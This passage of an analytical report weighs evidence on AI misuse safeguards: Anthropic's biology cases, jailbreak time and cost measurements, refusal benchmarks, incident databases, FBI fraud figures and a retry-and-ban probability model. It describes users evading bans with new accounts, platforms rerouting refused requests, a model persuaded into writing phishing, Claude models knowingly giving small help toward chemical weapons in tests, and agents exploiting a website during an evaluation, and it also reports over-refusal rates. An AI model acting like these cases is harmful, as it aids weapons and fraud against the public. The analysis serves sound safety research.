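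Moonshot saved some of Claude's answers to train its own models. Anthropic's research suggests that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the copied answers contain little biology, and that it doesn't gain Claude's safeguards. A biological classifier can't prevent this, because the individual exchanges may have nothing to do with biology.

### Three projects outside the classifiers' scope

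The reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application described a laboratory that planned to work with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. Its stated aim was to understand how to weaken a virus, and the classifiers didn't block the drafting. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would be equally useful for keeping a virus dangerous or making it worse.

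Both this application and the one on chikungunya proposed research on dangerous viruses, but only the chikungunya application openly proposed strengthening one. The classifier could not check that aim, just as a chatbot could not check whether a phishing email was really for a novel.

Opus 5 also handles the questions that Fable's classifiers block. A blocked user therefore loses Fable's extra ability but may still get a lot of help, depending on what Opus's classifiers cover.

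The fourth and fifth cases concerned venoms and toxins. One researcher used Claude to build a collection of animal toxins and software for improving them, explicitly to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. The collection also included toxins that cause paralysis. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research program and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Toxins do have medical uses. Doctors treat migraines with tiny doses of botulinum toxin, which several countries once tried to turn into a weapon, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

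The classifiers let most of this work through, which Anthropic says "was by design." It built them to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these two researchers were experts working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons.

The request for vagueness was a warning sign, but scientists also hide details from competitors. A classifier could not identify the reason for the vagueness without information about who was going to read the reports. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions. A scientist who did the same work in a supported country would not have broken that rule and might still have an account.

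### What the scientists intended

The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* calls the cases "several potential plots", which goes further than Anthropic does. The company told the newspaper it could not determine whether the research was legitimate. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced".

Some scientists in a weapons program may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a secret Soviet weapons program that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Unsophisticated users are more likely to state a harmful intent openly. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

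The National (2026) quotes a user on X who objected that nobody can verify Anthropic's account. The objection is fair, because without the names no outsider can judge whether, for example, the military institute's research was defensive. Anthropic also uses the cases to argue for trusted access, which it sells. But publishing the names could endanger scientists who may have done nothing wrong. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude helped write the code for avoiding Claude's own safeguards, an embarrassing detail that a company seeking only publicity would probably have left out.

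### How much harder biological safeguards are to break

Outside testers have measured how much better companies protect biology. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the time that its experts needed to find universal jailbreaks, which they found in every system they tested:

| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Biological requests, two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
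| The same model, other harmful requests and biological ones | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The Institute's figure of about 40 times more effort comes from comparing the two releases. A publicly known weakness was enough to break the older model, while the newer one required a new and complex attack. The attacks succeeded on 98% and 89% of requests, respectively. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it doesn't show that safeguards in general became 40 times stronger in six months.

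The comparison within one model is better evidence of whether protection carries over from one harm to another. The AI Security Institute reports that breaking the safeguards took 30 times as long for biological requests as for another kind of request, which it doesn't name. It notes that some safeguards are narrow in scope and that categories with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend. Differences in models' ability don't seem to explain much, since they accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in a public competition. The Institute concludes that safeguards depend mainly on how much effort a company puts into them.

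Seven hours would hardly delay a state laboratory with its own experts. A novice would probably need much longer, and many failed attempts would give the company a chance to notice and ban the account. The Institute also cautions that its tests of the two releases measured only whether a model complied, not whether the answers were accurate or a novice could use them.

Results from 2026 are mixed. In February, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reported that two of four leading models had withstood its attacks. FAR.AI combined known techniques in several hundred thousand prompts and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests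 in an area. It found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the likely cost above $14,000. The estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was under $300. For Grok 4.5, it was $58 across all the areas tested and $24 for hacking alone.

These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks, and $14,000 is very little for a government. The price differences between models matter most when attackers can switch models, since someone Fable refused could have broken Grok's safeguards for less than $60.

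Biology may no longer be the only well-defended area. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the Institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, compared with ten minutes for non-biological requests in the earlier test. The two times are only roughly comparable because the models were different and the requests may have been too.

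### Gaps within biology

Safeguards can be much stronger on some biological topics than on others. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on 542 questions that biologists wrote. Of these, 249 asked for information that a model should give to nobody, 149 concerned dual-use research that it should discuss only with verified researchers, and 144 were harmless. The least cautious model refused under 10% of the dangerous and dual-use questions, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. Every open-weight model refused less than half of those questions. SecureBio found "stark" gaps between topics but doesn't publicly identify them.

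Models could be more cautious without refusing biology questions in general. Almost every model answered almost every harmless question, and the lowest score was 75%. Most of the mistaken refusals were of harmless questions close to dangerous topics, so clearer rules might prevent many of them. Over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous and dual-use questions rose by almost 30%, while it answered as many harmless ones as before. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less cautious in the same period, so a good result can soon be out of date.

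Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the two models whose safeguards FAR.AI bypassed with few resources. SecureBio has not yet tested whether models resist jailbreaks. A model that refuses a plain question may still answer a disguised one.

In the toxin cases, the same question could come from someone developing a drug or someone developing a weapon, so clearer rules can't solve the problem. Even a classifier that could partly detect intent would mostly block honest people. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests from professional biologists served a weapons program, and that a classifier caught 95% of those and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest. It would block about 105 honest requests for every harmful one it caught.

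Other biological models lie outside a chatbot's safeguards. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes models that developers train on DNA instead of text. Some developers left virus data out of the training, but other people who obtain both the model and the data can add it later. A chatbot's safeguards can still matter, because coding agents such as Claude Code make biological software easier to use. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that some companies' policies are slowing public access to agents that use biological AI tools.

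### Trusted access and the researchers it shuts out

Anthropic concludes from the five cases that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. In August 2026 it was setting up a program for life scientists with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply for that model through a verification program. Anthropic also keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days by default, which could help expose a platform like the one in the chikungunya case. That platform had used a service that kept no records.

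OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits access to organizations. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation and describe research that fits their institution's mission. Under the terms, the organization must have controls against misuse by its own staff, name a person to oversee access, report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and cover the cost of claims against OpenAI if someone breaks the terms. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life sciences research, requires a separate application. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that OpenAI opened the model to eligible organizations worldwide in June.

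Such checks would probably have kept out the resellers and the bird flu researcher, who had registered with an automatically generated username. They would work less well against a real laboratory with a hidden purpose. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for their scientists, but a state weapons program would vouch for its own. Most of the scientists at Biopreparat could have described their purpose sincerely and been wrong about it. The paper also proposes monitoring what users do after approval, which is more likely to expose such a program than a check at the start.

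Researchers have complained about these restrictions on OpenAI's user forum, in a thread called *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. A virologist in Taiwan could not apply for trusted access because the university had no institutional account, and scientists there often pay for their own subscriptions. An immunology student in the United States reported that they could no longer use ChatGPT for half of their work. Another researcher feared that trusted access would favor major research centers over universities in countries such as Brazil, where scientists already have fewer resources.

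A forum thread attracts people with complaints, so it can't show how common these problems are. But OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions had blocked even researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency.

Some of the complaints should be addressed with a better classifier rather than verification. The virologist in Taiwan said that OpenAI's safeguards had blocked a question about acidity inside infected cells, which nobody should need a background check to ask. For more sensitive work, the immunology student proposed that individuals could qualify each year with a background check, academic records and publications. This would help students and scientists at small universities, although the student admitted that background checks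 would be harder outside the United States. The proposal would also be less protective, because a person working alone has no colleague to oversee their access or report their misuse.

A tiered system could preserve some of that oversight. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching access controls to the risk of each tool. A company might accept proof of identity and publications for most immunology but require an institution's supervision for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic already has part of what this would need. In its subscription plan for scientists, it verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add other researchers. But the plan doesn't unlock Fable for professional biology.

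Shutting out honest researchers also harms security. The virologist in Taiwan wrote that the policy was forcing a switch to other AI services, and the platform in the chikungunya case had built its rerouting for scientists who disliked refusals. Easier verification could reduce demand for such platforms, but not among scientists in regions that Anthropic doesn't serve, whom this platform described as its customers.

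## What incident databases, red-team tests and abuse disclosures each show

Almost everything known about the scientists in the biology cases comes from Anthropic. Figures for how long it takes to break safeguards come from testers, and most accounts of cloned-voice calls come from news stories collected in databases. Each of these records leaves out something different, so a kind of misuse can look common in one and rare in another.

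| Record | Who compiles it | What gets in | What is missing | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Editors or software, mostly working from news | Harms that somebody noticed, linked to AI and reported | Harms nobody linked to AI, failed attempts, often the tool | What kinds of harm have happened? |
| Red-team test | Researchers, journalists, companies, government institutes | Requests the testers chose to make | Real criminals and, usually, real victims | Can a persistent person get this help from this model? |
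| Abuse disclosure | The company that runs the model | Misuse the company detected and chose to publish | Undetected misuse, other companies' models, most of what happened to the victims | How did some real offenders use this model? |

### How the three databases work

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which covers harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, and editors combine news stories about the same event into one entry. A research assistant found many of the early entries by searching Google and opening promising links from the first three pages of results. The database's guidance is to treat its contents as representative of "public incidents", not of every incident known in the industry.

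The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, relies much more on software. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Two OpenAI models then sort the events that involve AI. An event is an incident if AI led to actual harm and a hazard if AI could plausibly lead to harm. The models also classify each article separately, and if these classifications differ from the event's label, the event gets the most common classification.

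This process can count one event several times, because articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry by mistake. The OECD also doesn't check the stories for accuracy. Its description of the monitor gives the daily number of incidents and hazards as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

By mid-November 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards, while entry numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1828. The OECD total includes hazards and probably some duplicates, so the tenfold difference doesn't show that the OECD has found ten times as much harm.

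A single entry in either database can also cover almost any amount of harm. The OECD lists *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* as one incident, although it combines $893 million of losses in the United States, £1.28 billion of fraud in Britain and online gambling fraud across Africa. In the AI Incident Database, a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims is one entry, and so is a fake kidnapping call that cost a mother in California $5,400.

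The MIT tracker uses a language model to classify reports in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of harm and severity. The model's classifications agree with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. Malicious use is the largest category, and the vast majority of it is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Because the tracker gets all its reports from the AI Incident Database, it can't independently confirm that fraud is common.

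### Why the counts don't measure frequency

The AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July 2026. Its editor, Daniel Atherton, grouped 27 of them under scams, impersonation and fraud. He warns that these groups don't measure how often each harm occurred, since they partly reflect what the database was researching at the time. The incident dates support his warning, as only 11 of the 27 are dated from those three months, while nine are from 2025 and one has a recorded date of January 2020.

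One editor's choice of where to search can change the totals considerably. After seeing reports of AI-made videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local news for earlier cases. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 entries in the political influence group concern Kosovo. The group had 16 entries in the previous three months, so it appears to have grown by more than half, but without the Kosovo entries it would have shrunk to 11. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Atherton had been searching other Balkan news sources during the earlier period.

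The database as a whole is growing faster. It added 101 entries from August to October 2025, 108 in the next three months, 109 in the three after that, and then 148. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (TIME), Booth (2026) quotes Atherton calling reported harms a "fraction" of what people experience. Atherton also told Booth that greater media scrutiny explains part of the increase.

The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. Both can be true if other AI news has grown even faster. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the coverage into 14 themes and compares how their shares change over time. A theme's share can fall while the harm gets worse, because journalists have moved on to newer topics.

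The best-known figures for 2025 have the same limits. TechRound (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents in the AI Incident Database for that year. Of these, 179 involved deepfakes (fake audio, video or images), 132 involved fraud, and 107 involved both. Deepfakes therefore appear in about half of the recorded incidents, but this doesn't show that they account for half of all AI harm. A fake video of a politician is easier to find and report than a scammer's use of a chatbot to translate love letters, which may never be discovered.

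If Cybernews counted incidents by when they happened, its total is also out of date, because the database has since added more cases from 2025.

The count is also a poor way to rank companies. ChatGPT appeared in 35 of the incidents, and Grok, Claude and Gemini appeared in 11 each. But ChatGPT has very many users, and its 35 cases include a German copyright dispute unrelated to misuse safeguards. Most entries don't name a tool, and Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Even a named company may not have made the tool. For example, an entry can name Meta because a fake advertisement ran on Facebook, even though the maker of the video is unknown.

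### Losses reported to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, so its figures don't depend on which cases journalists choose to cover. In 2025, 22,364 complaints included information related to AI, with losses of about $893 million. According to AARP (2026), an organization for older Americans, the FBI received more than a million complaints in all, with losses of $20.9 billion. AI therefore featured in about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses.

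The share varies a great deal by type of crime:

| Type of crime | All complaints in 2025 | Related to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

The share is lowest for the two crimes that depend mostly on written messages, including business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a boss or supplier to get a payment. The more likely reason is that victims can't tell whether AI wrote an email, though criminals may use AI less for these crimes. Investment scams often include a fake video of a celebrity, which victims may later recognize as AI-generated.

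Evidence from scam compounds also suggests that victims' complaints undercount AI use. All 34 insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues reported using ChatGPT every day, yet under 3% of romance-scam complaints to the FBI mention AI. Not all romance scams come from compounds, and the interviewees weren't a random sample, but these limitations probably can't explain such a large gap.

The FBI also believes that many victims don't realize how much AI was involved. It points out that investment fraud cost more than $8 billion, but complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $632 million of that. The gap alone doesn't prove the FBI's view, since some of the other scams may have used no AI.

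The AI figure could also be too high, because it appears to cover complaints that refer to AI. Some scammers sell investments in trading software that they falsely describe as AI, and their victims might mention AI even if the scammers never used it.

beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports an attempt by the Consumer Federation of America to correct for victims who never complain. The Federation estimates that the true losses in 2025 were over seven times those reported to the FBI, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. That is also about seven times the FBI's AI figure, so the Federation seems to have used the same multiplier for all fraud. This would correct for people who didn't report a scam, but not for those who reported it without knowing that AI was involved.

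The FBI's report doesn't give comparable AI totals for earlier years, so it can't yet show a trend. The losses are substantial, but they can't be linked to a particular company's safeguards because the report doesn't identify which AI products the criminals used.

### A worked example of two services with the same count

A simple formula shows why a count of incidents says so little about a safeguard:

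recorded incidents = attempts × pass rate × harm rate × reporting rate

Here the harm rate is the share of successful requests that lead to harm, and the reporting rate is the share of those harms that reach the database. Suppose that both are 10%, and compare two services:

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Pass rate | 1% | 50% |
| Successful requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
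| Cases of harm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 100 |

The database would show no difference between the services, although Service B's safeguards let harmful requests through 50 times as often. Service A has as many incidents only because far more people try to misuse it. A red-team test could easily show this difference in safeguards, since A would help with about one out of 100 similar requests and B with about 50. But the test couldn't show that A receives a million harmful requests.

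The count can also hide an improvement. Suppose Service B cuts its pass rate to 25%, and press coverage of the announcement doubles the reporting rate to 20%. The database would still record 100 incidents. A reader might conclude that the repair had failed, even though it had prevented half of the harm.

Real reporting rates are probably well below 10%. Cybernews found 132 fraud cases in the database for 2025, while the FBI received about 170 times as many AI-related complaints. The comparison is rough because one entry can cover thousands of victims, and the FBI's complaints include other crimes, such as harassment. But the database covers the whole world, while most of the FBI's complaints come from Americans.

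The reporting rate is also likely to differ between types of harm. If one in ten deepfake scams reached the database but only one in 1,000 scams with AI-written emails did, equal numbers of each scam would produce 100 times as many deepfake entries.

The formula oversimplifies misuse, because users can retry after a refusal and one successful request can harm many people. Anyone who uses it has to decide whether to count requests, users or victims and then keep to that choice.

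### What companies and testers can see

A company can see its users' requests, so it can describe misuse that no victim could have connected with its model. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. The customers could have discovered the theft, but they couldn't see the criminals' conversations with Claude, so without the disclosure a news story about the theft might never have mentioned AI.

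This advantage applies only to misuse that a company detects. A company that didn't look for misuse would have none to disclose and might appear to have no criminals among its users. A rise in published cases may therefore reflect better monitoring. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't appear in such disclosures unless they also use a company's service.

Companies then select cases from what they find, and Anthropic calls its September selection atypical. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts, far more than Anthropic could have described in detail. Spies and new techniques are probably overrepresented, and beginners who ask for a simple virus are probably nearly absent. The seven areas of harm in the report show where Anthropic found something worth publishing, but not how common each one is.

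Outsiders can sometimes check part of a disclosure. Anthropic describes Russian spies who tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices, and notes that Microsoft had published a report on the same method in July 2026. Microsoft's report is good evidence that the attacks took place. Claude's role in them is harder to confirm, because only Anthropic has the conversations.

Unlike incident databases and abuse disclosures, red-team tests include an exact number of attempts. Testers can repeat a request, change one condition and calculate a pass rate. But the rate describes what determined testers can do with the requests they chose, not what criminals do. It can also change a lot with the method, as it did between the Reuters test and the one by Mai and colleagues.

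Red-team tests can overstate or understate how easily real criminals could get past AI safeguards. The AI Security Institute's experts are much more skilled than a typical scammer, but a criminal group can keep trying for months, while testers usually have a fixed budget.

Testers may also leave out the requests that offenders actually make. A model could refuse every phishing request in a test and still be just as useful to the scam compounds for their routine work. Disclosures show what offenders ask for, so testers can include those requests in their next test.

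### Where the records agree and conflict

The incident databases, complaints to the FBI and the companies' disclosures all show that fraud is a major use of AI by criminals. The FBI's figures are the best confirmation of the databases because they come from victims instead of news stories. Recent database entries on scams, such as fake kidnappings, fake celebrity endorsements and requests from a supposed relative, also fit OpenAI's view that scammers mostly use AI in existing schemes.

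Some of the agreement between incident databases and abuse disclosures comes from the same cases appearing in both. The AI Incident Database has one entry for Google's allegations against the Outsider phishing group and another for the Chinese campaigns that OpenAI disclosed in June, so adding up the cases from both sources would count these twice.

Safety tests can also cause incidents. One entry reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to a later report in the AI Incident Database, AI agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Both are real failures, but neither involved a criminal trying to misuse a model, so they shouldn't count as evidence about misuse safeguards.

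The databases and disclosures conflict most clearly over what kind of AI criminals use. The databases contain many cases of fake videos and voices, while the disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly about text and code. Each record overrepresents what its compilers can see. Victims notice a fake video, and chatbot companies see text but not a video made with someone else's software, so neither record can show whether deepfakes or chatbots do more harm.

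The sources conflict in a similar way over cloned voices. Four of the 27 scam entries from May to July describe an AI-generated voice in a fake kidnapping or a call from a supposed relative. In the FBI's figures, "distress" scams of this type cost just over $5 million in 2025, less than 1% of all AI-related losses, while investment scams accounted for 71%. Both can be right because the entries count cases and the FBI's figures measure money lost, but someone who read only the news would probably overestimate the share of losses from cloned-voice calls.

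Incident databases and company disclosures also give different impressions of political influence campaigns. These campaigns are the second-largest group in the May to July roundup, but OpenAI and Anthropic found that most of the ones they stopped reached very few people. Fact-checkers are more likely to write about a fake that has already spread, while a company can find a campaign that almost nobody saw, so the databases may exaggerate the typical reach of AI propaganda.

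The incident databases contain almost no biological cases to compare with the other evidence. None of the ten groups in Atherton's roundup is about biological weapons. Yet Anthropic disclosed five worrying research projects, and testers have repeatedly broken biological safeguards. Anthropic's cases had no known victims and might never have reached the news without its report. The lack of biological cases in a database could mean that the safeguards work, that few people have tried to misuse AI in this way, or that nobody has noticed an attempt.

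The records are most useful when they cover the same event. Grok's sexualized images have an entry in the AI Incident Database, which establishes that the harm happened but shows little about its scale. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 images an hour. Reuters then measured how often Grok complied with requests after xAI announced its restrictions. If xAI had also disclosed how many requests its safeguards blocked and how many users kept trying, readers could have judged how much misuse the restrictions prevented.

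### What the duties to report incidents have added

The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act require developers to report some incidents to the authorities, but Booth notes that only the most serious or safety-critical ones meet the threshold. This excludes most of the fraud in these records. The FBI's AI-related complaints had an average loss of about $40,000, which can ruin a family but is not catastrophic in scale. Losses across thousands of these complaints total $893 million, though each case may fall below the reporting threshold.

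The duties also fall on developers, who may know nothing about the harm. A voice-cloning company can't report a fake kidnapping if neither the victim nor the police can identify the software. Any reports developers do make go to the authorities and don't automatically become public. So far, the laws have done little to fill the gaps in the public record of scams. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, which still relies on news articles.

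Mandatory reports could be more valuable for major hacking or biological incidents than for everyday fraud. If companies had to report every case above a threshold, they could not publish only the most interesting ones, which is one of the main weaknesses of voluntary disclosures. The reports would still omit cases the companies failed to detect. For everyday fraud, regulators would learn more from regular totals of blocked requests, banned accounts and confirmed victims than from reports of individual incidents.

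## Whether small, frequent harms predict large, rare ones

The public record contains thousands of reports of fraud involving AI and almost none of attempts to build a biological weapon. People who want to know whether safeguards would stop a catastrophe may therefore look to the fraud cases for evidence. Safety engineers have argued since the 1930s about a similar question, whether minor injuries predict fatal accidents, and some of what they learned applies to AI.

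### Three views of what a scam shows

On the early-warning view, small harms expose weaknesses before someone exploits them for something worse. GPT-5 recognized that a requested phishing email was a scam, then wrote it after a polite plea. A model so easily persuaded on one subject may be persuaded on others. Scams may also be evidence about the company, because preventing misuse of a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers is probably easier than many future safety problems. Poor work on it is a reason to doubt the company's work on harder ones.

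Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, comes close to this view. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports her criticism that Anthropic has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI. Her criticism is about priorities, so someone could agree with it and still think that harm from scams doesn't help predict harm from weapons.

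The separate-protection view is that companies guard against the gravest harms with safeguards that scammers never encounter. Ryan Greenblatt makes the best case for it in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a post from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2. He accepts that users could get those models to do anything, but argues that a company could still prevent a catastrophe. It would remove sensitive biology from the main model's training data and offer a second model to people who need that knowledge. Users of the second model would show a passport and pay perhaps five times as much. Several AI monitors would check their requests, human experts would review the most suspicious ones, and the company would report anyone it caught to the FBI. If a company did all this, whether its ordinary chatbot writes scam emails would be very weak evidence about the risk of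 biological misuse.

On the shared-layer view, scams are evidence only about the safeguards that every kind of misuse has to get past, mainly account enforcement and the judgment of a user's intent. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) explains that judging intent is hard in every domain because safeguards don't know a request's real-world context, so they sometimes refuse honest users and help harmful ones. A model has this problem whether the user claims to be writing a novel or developing a vaccine.

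The three views make different predictions:

| View | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Models and companies that fail on scams also fail on weapons | A model that writes scams but reliably resists weapons requests |
| Separate protection | Results on scams don't predict results on weapons | The same weakness turning up in both |
| Shared layers | Bans and judgments of intent fail in similar ways everywhere, while specialized classifiers don't | Bans that last against weapons researchers but not against scammers |

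### The accident triangle and its critics

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle and concluded that the ratio is roughly fixed and that minor and major accidents have the same causes. If both were true, preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones in proportion.

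Minor and fatal accidents sometimes have the same causes. *Beyond the Safety Triangle* discusses the example of an object that falls from a crane and could kill, graze or miss a person below. But many minor accidents could never have killed anyone. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* quotes Michael Taubitz, a former safety director at General Motors, who noticed in the late 1980s that the hazards behind the company's deaths had nothing to do with sprains and strains. He found the safety triangle "a huge barrier" when he tried to convince senior managers of this.

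*Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, a study of incidents at seven multinational companies, supports him. Only 21% of reported incidents could realistically have led to a death or a life-changing injury. The researchers compared the causes of 55 incidents with this potential and 35 without it. Failures of rules meant to save lives, such as those for working at heights, caused 42% of the first group and none of the second. The samples were small, and the study left out explosions and other disasters with many deaths.

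A much larger study gives the triangle partial support. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) covered more than 25,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Each permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death at the same mine the next year by 6.6. Much of that was because busier mines have more accidents of every kind. Accounting for hours worked and other incidents reduced the figure to about 1.4.

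Incidents without any injury still predicted deaths slightly, while the two categories of less serious injury did not. About three quarters of the incidents without injury were collapses of a mine's roof or walls, which could easily have killed someone, which helps explain the difference. The result also depended on how the researchers measured severity, since mines that lost more than 100 working days to injuries in a year did have higher odds of a death. Yorio and Moore conclude that reducing minor incidents should reduce deaths, but that nobody can say by how much.

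### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while starting up a unit. The liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* from the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents.

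The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel, found that BP's improving injury figures had helped create "a false sense of confidence" that the company was controlling its major hazards. Most workplace injuries come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. Preventing an explosion takes different work, such as inspecting equipment and making sure alarms function.

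Smaller incidents of the same kind as the 2005 disaster gave BP better evidence of the risk than minor injuries such as sprained ankles did. The CSB counted eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004 involving the same disposal drum and stack. Two were fires, and six were near misses in which flammable vapor escaped.

An AI company could repeat BP's mistake by citing the small share of phishing requests that get past its safeguards as evidence about weapons requests. Critics make a similar mistake if they infer from a large share that the protection against weapons is weak. Either inference is sound only if both kinds of request must pass the same safeguard. The refining industry responded to Texas City with a 2010 standard for measuring major hazards separately. AI companies could likewise publish separate figures for each area of harm.

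Heinrich's ratio doesn't carry over to deliberate misuse. Chance may decide whether a falling object kills someone or misses, but a scam is not a bioterrorist attack that happened to fail, so the number of scams can't be used to estimate the number of attempted attacks. Attackers also adapt. Unlike liquid held back by a refinery valve, a person who gets a refusal can reword the request. The nearest equivalent to the incidents at BP's drum is serious misuse that safeguards only partly stopped, such as the Yemeni group's work on rocket guidance.

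### How the views fare against the cases

Comparisons between companies give the early-warning view some support. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did better than Google's and xAI's in both Heiding and Lermen's phishing test and FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks. This is weak evidence, because with only four companies, two unrelated tests would put the same two companies ahead one time in six. If the pattern is real, it probably reflects how much effort each company puts into its safeguards overall. It can also change quickly, since a later version of Grok refused every conversation in Squire's furniture scam.

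Across different kinds of harm, the evidence better fits the separate-protection view. AISI found that the strength of safeguards varies hugely with the type of request. Anthropic's classifiers also blocked a request for Claude's help with the chikungunya grant application. Someone who knew only that Claude had written phishing emails would not have predicted that block.

But grave subjects may not have separate protection in every setting. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports tests in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while operating a computer, sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help toward developing chemical weapons. Refusal training had evidently not generalized to this setting, even though few requests are more obviously harmful. A separate classifier might still have stopped the models, but the refusals failed much as they had with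 phishing.

The evidence for the shared-layer view is stronger. Scam centers often try to come back after a ban, and the operator of the biology platform did so within days. Within weeks the platform's developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic also traced the reseller account behind the pox virus application to proxies shared with a network of accounts it had already banned. The customer was working on an unusually dangerous subject but got access by the same means scammers use.

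Judging intent was just as hard in the more serious cases. Anthropic says buying goods for weapons programs is particularly hard to detect because each request looks ordinary. It gives a similar explanation for the dating apps, where no single exchange revealed the deception.

The shared-layer view therefore fits the cases best, but its list of shared safeguards should include refusal training. A Chinese police academy student got past a refusal with further prompting, as the Reuters reporters had, and the chemical weapons tests suggest that this can work even when the request is grave.

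### What repeated attempts do to a low pass rate

If a request succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a safeguard stops 99% of requests, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the safeguard may stop only about a third of people who are that persistent.

Bans change this considerably. Suppose that each try also carries a 5% chance of a ban, and that the user continues until one or the other happens. With *b* as the chance of a ban, the probability that success comes first is

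*p* / (*p* + *b* − *pb*)

which is about 17% here. But if the user can open new accounts and use five in all, the chance of success rises to about 60%, and with 13 accounts it passes 90%. Resellers have thousands.

In this example, preventing a user from returning with new accounts reduces the risk more than halving the model's pass rate. Halving the rate to 0.5% would lower the five-account user's chance from 60% to 38%, whereas limiting that user to one account would lower it to 17% without changing the model.

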